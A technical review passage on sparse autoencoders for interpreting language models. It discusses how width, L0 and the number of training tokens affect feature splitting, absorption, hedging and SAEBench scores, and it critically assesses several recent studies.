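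Interpretability scores probably rise with width because narrow, specific latents are easier to describe. In the SAEBench test, a language model describes a latent, then uses that description to pick out which of 14 passages activate it. Four of the passages activate the latent and are chosen for, or weighted towards, strong activation. The other ten are random. If a latent fails to activate on some cases its description covers, its score drops only when one of those cases appears among the random passages. Interpretability scores can therefore rise with width while absorption gets worse.

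The decline in SCR is hard to interpret, and not only because the metric is noisy. SCR deletes a fixed number of latents for a concept such as gender. The main results are for 20 deleted latents, which is 0.12% of a 16k SAE but only 0.03% of a 65k one. The wider SAE might score worse simply because the test changes a smaller part of it.

To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared the 16k and 65k SAEs again after deleting 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents. Most SAE types still did worse at the larger width, so the choice of 20 does not explain the decline. The check does not quite compare equal fractions of latents, which would mean deleting 20 from the narrow SAE and 80 from the wide one. But if deleting too few latents were the whole problem, the gap should close as more are deleted.

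In this breakdown, ReLU SAEs improved between widths of 16k and 65k, which also complicates the claim that only Matryoshka SAEs improve with width. However, ReLU SAEs had the lowest SCR scores of all the types, and Matryoshka SAEs had the highest.

The pattern also depends on the language model. In Pythia-160M, reconstruction behaved much as it did in Gemma 2 2B, but SCR, absorption and sparse probing behaved quite differently, and Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect such a small model represents professions and spelling too weakly for the tests to work. They suggest feature splitting and absorption cause the decline in Gemma 2 2B.

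### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one latent in a narrow SAE appears as several more specific latents in a wider one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters.

A split can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect the letter in either case can use both latents, and for some purposes having two is more useful than having one.

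They also give a way to count splits. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a token's first letter from the single most useful latent, then repeat this with two latents, three, and so on. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The second latent clearly raised F1 for "L" but changed it little for "N". Among Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 65k latents, splits were more common at low L0.

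Splitting would explain the SCR results. Suppose a narrow SAE represents gender mostly with 15 latents and a wide one spreads the same information over 60. Deleting 20 latents would remove nearly all of the gender information from the narrow SAE, but only about a third from the wide one. The wide SAE may contain everything the narrow one does, but a person has to find more latents to see or change it.

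### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Wider SAEs also have latents for concepts that narrower ones lack. Templeton and colleagues found latents for particular chemical elements in a large SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet that were missing from a smaller one. They also found that a concept's frequency in the training data predicts how wide an SAE must be before the concept gets its own latent.

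The allocation model of Michaud and colleagues suggests an explanation. If every feature needs just one latent, an SAE with $m$ latents should represent the $m$ most common features. If a feature's frequency is also inversely proportional to its frequency rank, an SAE must be ten times as wide to represent a feature that is ten times rarer.

This is only a rough guide. Width here means the number of live latents, and frequency means how often the feature occurs in the SAE's own training text. A feature that makes up a large part of the activation when it occurs is more likely to get a latent than a faint one that is equally common. Some latents also go to variations on common features, which leaves fewer for rare features.

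If an SAE has no latent for a concept, that is weak evidence that the language model doesn't represent the concept, which may be too rare for an SAE of that width to learn.

### Why sparsity pressure favours absorption

Absorption is a worse problem than ordinary splitting because the general latent remains and looks reliable. Chanin and colleagues explain absorption with a feature for "starts with S" and a feature for the word "short". The "starts with S" feature is present whenever the "short" feature is.

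The obvious solution has one latent for each feature, with both active on "short". Another solution gives the same reconstruction by adding the S direction to the "short" latent's output and switching the general latent off for that word.

| | Active latents on "sand" | Active latents on "short" | Total over 1,000 S-words, 20 of them "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 2 | 1,020 |
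| Absorption | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

This count excludes latents for other properties of these words. Absorption saves 20 activations without reducing accuracy, so any training method that rewards sparsity will favour it.

To show that training can get there gradually, Chanin and colleagues let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much absorption there is:

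| | Latent 1, "starts with S" | Latent 2, "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_2$ |
| Writes | $f_1$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On an S-word other than "short", the input is $f_1$. Latent 1 takes the value 1, latent 2 stays at 0, and the output is $f_1$. On "short", the input is $f_1 + f_2$, so latent 1 takes the value $1-\delta$ and latent 2 takes the value 1. The output is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

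which is exact for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty adds up the latents' values. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ that of any other S-word, the average penalty is proportional to

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The loss falls steadily from $2p_{11} + p_{10}$ without absorption to $p_{11} + p_{10}$ with full absorption, even though the number of active latents does not drop until $\delta$ reaches 1.

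The proof lets the "short" latent's decoder column grow longer than 1, which many training recipes forbid. Fixing the length at 1 weakens the incentive but does not remove it. Latent 2 then needs a value of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to write the same vector, and the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty but limit how many latents can be active on each token. With absorption, "short" needs one fewer active latent, so the SAE can use another latent to reconstruct something else.

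### Absorption in practice

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four known features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but learned the pattern above when one feature could occur only alongside another.

Absorption can also happen when the overlap is imperfect. In another run, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both features were present, the general latent was still active, but at 0.67 instead of its usual 1.00. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

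The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 59. One of its latents looks like a detector for "starts with S" and reaches an F1 of 0.81. It's active on most S-words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" is active instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S direction as the main latent's is, but it's about five times as strong when active, so it contributes a similar amount along the S direction.

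Chanin and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 2B uses that contribution by setting the "short" latent to zero while the model was naming the first letter of the word. This hurt the answer far more than zeroing any other latent. When they removed the S direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It increased with width and decreased with L0. The effect of width makes sense because a latent for "short" has to exist before it can absorb anything. A wider SAE can give less common S-words their own latents, and each of these can make another gap in the general latent.

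These rates are not interchangeable with SAEBench's absorption scores. Chanin and colleagues count a case of absorption only if all the main latents for a letter are inactive and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. They expect this rule to miss many cases. The rule also doesn't work in roughly the last third of Gemma 2 2B's layers, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

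Karvonen and colleagues instead measure what share of the S direction comes from latents other than the main ones:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{S direction written by other latents}}{\text{S direction written by main and other latents}}.$$

The second method also counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once, and it works at every layer. It scores a token only if a linear probe gets the token's letter right and the main latents account for less of the S direction than the activation contains. In the settings used, any other latent that adds to the S direction can count as absorbing. A rate of 10% under the first method and a score of 10% under the second would describe quite different SAEs.

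### Stitching SAEs together

Examples like "short" show only how a single latent can change. To measure how much of a wider SAE is new, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one SAE to another, which they call stitching. Stitching is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of its latents' contributions.

For each latent in the wider SAE, they find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the narrower one. If this similarity is below a threshold, they call the latent novel. Otherwise, they call it a reconstruction latent, because it mostly reconstructs something the narrower SAE already had.

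They chose the threshold by adding latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents, one at a time, to an SAE with 768 and measuring the error. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, while those above it tended to raise the error because the combined SAE's output then contained the same information twice. For two Gemma Scope SAEs the threshold was 0.4, so a threshold measured on one set of SAEs does not carry over to another.

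Novel latents can be added directly to the narrower SAE, but reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents above the threshold and swap each connected group as a whole. Adding novel latents raises L0, while swapping groups usually lowers it, because the wider SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. By repeating the two steps, they moved from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288, and the error fell on average along the way.

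Of the 1,536 latents in the wider SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. Adding all of them to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the difference in error between the two SAEs.

One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. The table gives the mean squared error of both SAEs on inputs with and without this latent active.

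| SAE | Latent inactive | Latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.23 | 2.52 | 0.29 |
| 768 latents | 2.70 | 3.29 | 0.59 |

Both SAEs have higher error on these inputs, but the increase is twice as large for the SAE without the latent. Averages over all 657 novel latents follow a similar pattern. The narrower SAE misses part of what these features contribute, rather than only describing them coarsely.

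Random differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of the latents had a nearest-neighbour match above 0.7. One-to-one matching would give a lower figure, but they used the same nearest-neighbour method across widths and found a much smaller share.

### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the wider SAEs closely resembled several latents in a narrower one, which simple splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs two active latents to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it needs only one active latent and is sparser, although it has learned nothing that the smaller SAE lacked.

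To look for such combinations in a real SAE, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for rugby into latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R.

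To test the descriptions of the parts, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which of five latents each set of descriptions belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE's reconstruction only slightly worse.

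Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. Their evidence is that the novel latents show narrow SAEs to be incomplete, while the meta-SAE suggests that wide SAEs contain latents that can be divided. There may be no width that avoids both problems, and they advise trying several widths on the task at hand.

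Their own tests of SAEs on practical tasks fit this advice. When a single latent was used as a classifier, the best width varied across eight datasets. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the latents for one category affects only that category. Scores on it generally fell as width increased, but not with every increase.

A defender of canonical features could argue that the language model may still use a direction with recognisable parts as a single unit. Einstein was a German physicist, so we would expect his direction to share something with those for Germany and science even if later layers use it as a whole. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE only shows how directions relate to each other, so settling the question would require testing whether later layers respond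 to the whole direction in a way that its parts can't explain.

The defender can also blame the training method. Sparsity pressure favors a combined latent such as "blue square", and Matryoshka SAEs show that a different loss can reduce such effects. All eight GPT-2 SAEs also had an L0 between 35 and 44, so the experiments tested changes in width with little change in sparsity. The widest had 98,304 latents, far fewer than the largest SAEs in other work.

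This reply leaves open the possibility that canonical features exist and that some other method could find them. It doesn't answer the paper's main argument, which is against the idea that a wide enough ordinary SAE could find them. Leask and colleagues are themselves unsure whether canonical features exist.

### What goes wrong when L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an SAE has a correct L0, and that an SAE trained with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice in the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

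The reason is that features are correlated. Suppose feature A is present on a fraction $p$ of all tokens, and on a fraction $q$ of the tokens where feature B is present. L0 is so low that the SAE often has no place left for A's latent. Let the SAE's fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ supply the average amount of A, which is $p$. When B's latent is active, it can write an extra amount $c$ of A as well. The average squared error in A's direction on those tokens is

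$$q(1-p-c)^2 + (1-q)(p+c)^2,$$

and the best choice is $c = q - p$. If the features tend to occur together, B's latent should include some of A. If they tend to avoid each other, it should include a negative amount of A. Two examples:

| $p$ | $q$ | Best $c$ | Error with $c = 0$ | Error with best $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Either way, reconstruction improves, but B's latent no longer represents B alone. Negative correlations are a particular problem because nearly all pairs of topics in language occur together less often than chance would predict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component.

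They tested this on artificial data with five features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that solution. The latents for the four features correlated with the first feature each gained a component of it, with the same sign as the correlation. None of these latents gained a component of the other three features, because the four were uncorrelated with one another.

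A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, the SAE learned some mixed latents but got many right. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some extent. Setting L0 too low was therefore worse than setting it too high in this test.

Reconstruction is a misleading measure here because the trained SAE can score better than a correct SAE, meaning one built from the true features. With both limited to an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73 and the correct SAE had an error of 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAE explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although its latents hardly resembled the true features. Most papers on new SAE designs plot reconstruction against sparsity, and a researcher who compared these two SAEs that way would reject the correct one.

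### Searching for a suitable L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a measurable sign of feature mixing that doesn't depend on it. A latent for a single feature should have almost no overlap with activations that don't contain the feature, while a latent that mixes many features will overlap with far more activations.

They take a batch of $b$ activations, subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$, and project each one onto all $m$ decoder directions. They sort the resulting $b \times m$ numbers from largest to smallest and read off the one at position $n \times b$:

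$$s_n = \text{the } (n \times b)\text{th largest projection}.$$

If $n$ is well above any plausible L0, this number belongs to a latent that ought to be inactive, so it should be close to zero. They train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the lowest score. On the data with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both values of $n$ they tried. The average cosine similarity between the SAE's decoder directions also worked well.

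For language models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens of the Pile and set $n$ to 16,000, about half the width. In Llama 3.2 1B, the score had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat part. They therefore recommend choosing the L0 at the "elbow", just before the score rises sharply as L0 falls. The elbow was at an L0 of around 200 in both models.

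Sparse probing is a separate check because, unlike the score, it uses labelled concepts. On a benchmark with more than 100 classification tasks, SAEs in both models did best near the elbow. The result was similar for SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 200 to 250. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

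The method is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the right one. It requires a series of SAEs, and locating the elbow takes some judgement. The score also does not always rise much when L0 is too high, and it barely rose for JumpReLU SAEs in layer 12. These SAEs also kept more of their probing performance at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that giving each latent its own threshold helps, because each can then settle near its best firing rate.

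They also found signs that no single L0 suits all latents. At an L0 of 750, most projections in a BatchTopK SAE were even closer to zero than at 200, but a large group were very high. They guess that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. Unlike in the artificial data, the "correct" L0 of a real SAE is probably a compromise between latents.

### Feature hedging in narrow SAEs

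An SAE can also mix correlated features because it has too few latents, as *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the effect of a low L0 as another version of the same problem. An SAE with too few latents has none for some features, while an SAE with a low L0 may have a latent for a feature but often cannot activate it within the L0 limit. In both cases, the SAE lowers its error by adding some of the missing feature to latents for features that tend to occur with it.

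The example of "short" shows how this differs from absorption. Suppose an SAE is too narrow to have a latent for "short", and 2% of S-words are "short". The direction that minimizes average error for the "starts with S" latent is then $f_1 + 0.02 f_2$, so the latent adds a little of the "short" direction to the reconstruction of every S-word. The effect is tiny because "short" is rare, but a feature present on half of all S-words would contribute $0.5$.

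| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | too few latents, or too low an L0 | sparsity pressure on features where one implies the other |
| Effect on "starts with S" | its direction includes some of "short" | it is silent on "short" |
| Effect of more width | less hedging | more absorption |
| Effect of a higher L0, up to a point | less hedging | less absorption |

The third row is another reason to doubt that an ideal width exists. More latents allow an SAE to represent features separately, but they also give it more of the specific latents that can absorb general ones. A higher L0 reduces both mixing and absorption until it becomes high enough to cause mixing itself.

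### The best L0 depends on the measure

SAEBench gives a less tidy picture than a single correct L0. Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs with an L0 from 20 to about 1,000 and found that the best value depends on the task:

| L0 | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Low | easier interpretation by people |
| Moderate | sparse probing and SCR, in some cases |
| High | reconstruction, less absorption, RAVEL, targeted probe perturbation |

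They recommend 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation did best above 400, which surprised them.

This partly supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Both tests depend on separate latents for separate concepts, so mixing concepts in one latent should harm the results. Karvonen and colleagues offer nearly the same explanation, that a low L0 forces several concepts into a few active latents. The best single-latent probing result in SAEBench also came from ReLU SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 above 200.

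By contrast, the interpretability results favor lower L0, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. In Chanin and colleagues' tests on first letters, latents at low L0 had high precision and low recall, meaning they were usually right when active but missed many cases. The reverse was true at high L0. Someone who looks only at the passages that activate a latent most will notice poor precision but not poor recall, and so will tend to prefer the SAE with the lower L0.

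The same tests are also evidence that an L0 of 200 is not the best choice in general. The first-letter latents with the best F1, which counts both false positives and false negatives, came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results varied from letter to letter. The studies probably disagree because they measured different things and, to some extent, because they used different types of SAE. They all used Gemma 2 2B, so the choice of language model cannot explain the disagreement.

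It is also unclear how the best L0 changes with width. The main language-model experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* used a single width. A narrow SAE has no latents for many of the features present on a token, so its best L0 could well be lower than a wide SAE's. If so, comparing two widths at the same L0 may favor one of them.

For now, the safest way to compare widths is to train autoencoders of each width at several L0 values and compare the whole curves. Karvonen and colleagues recommend this, with L0 values from 20 to 200. But if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right about Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of that range is too low, and extending it to at least 400 would be better.

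## How many training tokens are enough

Most benchmark scores of a 16k SAE improve little after the first 50 million training tokens. The directions of its latents keep changing for much longer, so studying particular latents requires more training tokens than getting good average scores.

### Checkpoints from a single run

Karvonen and colleagues saved copies of their 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs before training and after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens, and ran SAEBench on each copy. Many metrics made most of their gain by 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, and rose slowly afterwards. The researchers caution that the later training may still matter, because a small rise in a score can go with a large change in the quality of the latents, and wider SAEs may need longer training.

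A checkpoint at 50 million tokens also differs from an SAE whose training run was planned to end there. The SAEBench recipe lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training, which usually improves reconstruction. Only the checkpoint at 500 million tokens benefited from this. The earlier checkpoints therefore probably reconstruct less well than SAEs from planned runs of the same length would, and some of the gain between 150 and 500 million tokens comes from the schedule rather than the extra text.

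The first ReLU checkpoint, at 5 million tokens, probably has a higher L0 than the later ones because the sparsity penalty is just under half its final strength at that point. The recipe raises the penalty from zero over 5,000 steps, or about 10 million tokens. The TopK SAEs don't have this problem because they have no sparsity penalty.

### Separate runs at four budgets

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained separate SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of every run. This is closer to the question that someone training an SAE with limited compute would ask.

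They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on each of three language models: Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. The SAEs had widths of 16k and 65k, except on Qwen3-8B, where all were 65k. They trained the ReLU SAEs with six penalty strengths and the other types with L0 targets of 80 and 160. The training and evaluation code followed SAEBench, including its batch size of 2,048.

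The table gives the average score of the 500-million-token SAEs minus that of those trained on fewer tokens, for Gemma 2 2B. A positive number means the extra tokens helped. An asterisk marks differences with a p-value below 0.05 in a paired t-test.

| Metric | ReLU, vs 5M | ReLU, vs 50M | BatchTopK, vs 5M | BatchTopK, vs 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | +0.005* | +0.002* | +0.007* | +0.002 |
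| Automated interpretability | +0.020* | +0.006 | +0.032* | +0.003 |
| Sparse probing | +0.018* | +0.004 | −0.022 | −0.006 |
| One minus absorption | −0.098* | −0.030* | −0.032 | −0.055 |
| SCR | +0.007 | +0.003 | −0.055 | −0.034 |
| TPP | +0.001* | 0.000 | −0.023 | −0.018 |
| RAVEL | +0.016 | +0.005 | +0.024* | +0.009 |
| Unlearning | +0.009 | −0.008 | +0.060 | +0.047* |

The differences in loss recovered look tiny because nearly all the scores are close to 1. The percentage of loss that an SAE fails to recover is more informative. For the 16k BatchTopK SAE with $k = 80$, it was 2.1% at 5 million tokens, 1.5% at 50 million and 1.3% at 500 million. Compared with the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, the one trained on 5 million left about 60% more loss unrecovered, and the one trained on 50 million left about 15% more.

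The results for wider SAEs only partly support the idea that they need more tokens. With $k = 80$, the 65k BatchTopK SAE kept improving after 50 million tokens, from 1.3% to 1.0% unrecovered, but with $k = 160$ it stayed at 0.8%. Differences this small are close to the rounding error in the published scores.

Interpretability scores in Gemma 2 2B had nearly reached their final values by 50 million tokens. In Pythia-160M they were still rising, and the 65k BatchTopK SAE with $k = 80$ went from 0.736 at 50 million tokens to 0.783 at 500 million. However, its measured L0 was far above 80, falling from 352 at 5 million tokens to 316 at 50 million and 268 at 500 million. Since a lower L0 tends to raise interpretability scores, some of this late gain may come from sparsity. The BatchTopK SAEs for the two larger models stayed close to their target L0, so they are better evidence of the effect of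 more training tokens.

Absorption got worse with more training tokens. In the 65k ReLU SAE with the second-strongest penalty, it rose from 36% at 5 million tokens to 50% at 500 million. A briefly trained SAE, like a narrow one, may have low absorption only because it has few specific latents.

The remaining metrics don't support a strong conclusion. The sparse probing score for the 16k BatchTopK SAE with $k = 80$ went from 0.732 to 0.787, down to 0.729 and up to 0.765 as the token budget grew, which looks more like chance than learning. For ReLU, the TPP difference at 5 million tokens is statistically significant but only 0.001. Unlearning scores also fluctuate, although BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens were 0.047 below the reference.

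Ghosh and colleagues take the lack of significant differences on several metrics to mean parity with the reference. This conclusion is too strong for BatchTopK, because each average covers only four pairs of SAEs (two widths and two values of $k$), and a t-test on so few pairs can easily miss a real difference. The ReLU averages deserve more weight because they cover 12 pairs, and they support the claim that most scores are close to their final value by 50 million tokens.

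### Choosing which activations to keep

A trainer limited to 5 million activations could also try to pick good ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This subset covers the activation space more evenly, but it no longer resembles the activations from ordinary text.

Random samples matched the full stream almost exactly in length and average direction. For Gemma 2 2B, the average norm of the farthest-point samples was 29% above that of the full stream with 5 million activations and 19% above it with 50 million. The other two language models showed the same pattern. This is expected because the vectors farthest from all others tend to be long. The recipe had already removed activations more than ten times as long as a reference norm, and the shift would probably have been larger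 without that filter.

SAEs trained on farthest-point samples had higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons across all models, SAE types and budgets. They did worse on reconstruction and SCR. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, farthest-point sampling hurt reconstruction more than a hundredfold cut in data did. On average, SAEs trained on 50 million farthest-point activations had a lower loss recovered than those trained on 5 million random ones. Farthest-point sampling did better on unlearning in some settings, but none of the average differences on Gemma 2 2B was statistically significant.

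The interpretability gain may have little to do with diversity. Both kinds of SAE used the same $k$, but the farthest-point ones had a much lower L0 when tested on ordinary text, probably because BatchTopK's fixed threshold was learned on long vectors and is too high for vectors of ordinary length. The lower L0 alone could explain the higher interpretability scores.

The randomly trained SAEs give a rough estimate of how L0 affects the score. At a width of 16k and 50 million tokens, they scored 0.778 at an L0 of 160 and 0.835 at an L0 of 80, so halving L0 raised the score by 0.057. If the score changes at that rate throughout, the farthest-point SAEs' lower L0 should raise their scores by the amounts below.

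| Setting | L0, random | L0, farthest-point | Gain expected from L0 alone | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 80$ | 80 | 58 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| $k = 160$ | 160 | 116 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

On average, the lower L0 accounts for the whole gain. For the 65k SAEs, the gain expected from the lower L0 and the actual gain are both about 0.024. This estimate is based on a few noisy scores, but it suggests that training on random activations with a smaller $k$ could give the same benefit. By the same calculation, the lower L0 accounts for less than half of the damage to reconstruction, so training on unusual activations seems to harm reconstruction in itself.

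Farthest-point sampling also saves less compute than the size of the subset suggests. Selecting 5 million activations from a stream of 500 million still requires running the language model on all 500 million tokens.

### Whether the same latents come back

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether SAEs with similar scores also had similar latents by matching the latents of each smaller-budget SAE one-to-one with those of the 500-million-token reference. They did this twice, once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

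| Language model | SAE type | Shared at 5M | Shared at 25M | Shared at 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B recovered nearly as much loss with 50 million training tokens as with 500 million, but fewer than a third of the latents at 50 million had a close match in the reference. That share was still rising quickly between 25 and 50 million tokens.

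The percentage of latents that count as shared depends heavily on the threshold. For BatchTopK autoencoders trained on Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens, it was 73% at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Many latents therefore had a recognisable match that pointed in a rather different direction.

A weaker test has no threshold and requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings pair a latent with the same partner. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, 67% of latents passed at 5 million tokens and 83% at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that SAEs learn latents with recognisable counterparts early in training and refine them later.

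The paper's examples make the early counterparts look doubtful. In a low-similarity pair, the latent from the 5-million-token SAE responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. In a medium-similarity pair, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions, code and lists. The latents matched only in the high-similarity pair, where both responded to comparative words, such as those before "than". A pair without high similarity is therefore weak evidence that the two SAEs share a feature.

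### When more data should lead to the same features

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an SAE trained on part of the data should end up with the same features as one trained on all of it. Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss of an SAE with weights $\theta$, and let $R^{*}$ be the lowest expected loss that any such SAE can reach. The trainer cannot compute $R$ and minimises the average loss on the training data instead. Let $a$ be the largest gap between those two losses for any $\theta$, and let $\eta$ be the amount by which training misses the lowest possible average. The trained weights $\hat\theta$ then satisfy

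$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^{*} + 2a + \eta.$$

More data shrinks $a$, and better training shrinks $\eta$, so the expected loss approaches its minimum. This alone does not determine which features the SAE learns, because a very different SAE might have almost the same loss.

The proof therefore also assumes that any SAE whose directions differ from the best ones by at least $\varepsilon$ has an expected loss at least $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ above the minimum. If $2a + \eta$ is smaller than $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, the trained directions must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best ones. If this holds for both the smaller and the larger budget, the two SAEs' directions are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. A second result is that the encoder and decoder matchings pair the same latents if the best directions are also clearly separate from one another.

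The argument rests on four assumptions, and real SAEs can fail each of them.

| Assumption | How a real SAE can fail it |
|---|---|
| Both SAEs train towards the same expected loss | The trainer selects unusual activations, or the two runs end with different penalties |
| The training data gives a good estimate of the loss for every possible SAE | Rare features appear too few times |
| There is one best SAE, apart from the order of its latents, and clearly different ones have a higher loss | Several different sets of latents do equally well |
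| Training gets close to the lowest possible loss | Training stops early or settles in a worse solution |

The first assumption holds under random sampling but not under farthest-point sampling. Whether the second holds depends mostly on the number of training tokens. A feature present on one token in a million appears about five times in 5 million tokens and 500 times in 500 million, so a small number of tokens may be enough for the common features but far too few for the rare ones.

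The third assumption is the most doubtful. A dead latent can point anywhere without changing the loss. If a model represents something as an evenly filled circle, the latents that cover the circle can rotate together and reconstruct it just as well. In such cases many SAEs are equally good, and training on more tokens will not make two runs converge to the same one.

A flat loss curve is poor evidence that an SAE's latents have settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between runs with different seeds kept rising for over 1,000 epochs.

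The theorem describes what happens as data grows without limit, so it gives no reason to expect that 50 million tokens, or 500 million, is enough for any particular SAE. The reference may also be far from converged, since even the SAEs that converged fastest in Gao and colleagues' sweep needed more than 500 million tokens.

### Did the short runs also take fewer steps?

At a batch size of 2,048, one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,440 steps, compared with about 244,000 for 500 million. The smaller-budget SAEs could therefore differ from the reference because they saw less varied data or because they had fewer updates, and someone training an SAE would respond differently to each cause.

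Ghosh and colleagues write that the number of steps is the same at every budget, but also that each activation is used only once. These statements contradict each other if the batch size is constant, so it is unclear from the paper which procedure was used.

The appendix adds another puzzle. It lists a sparsity warm-up of 5,000 steps, which is twice as long as a single pass over 5 million activations. If the ReLU runs had stopped after 2,440 steps, their penalty would have reached only about half its intended value. The reference SAEs include some that used exactly half the penalty of others, so we can predict roughly what L0 an unfinished warm-up would have produced. These are the figures for the 16k ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

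| Intended penalty | L0 at 500M | L0 at 5M | L0 at 500M with half the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 84 | 83 | 271 |
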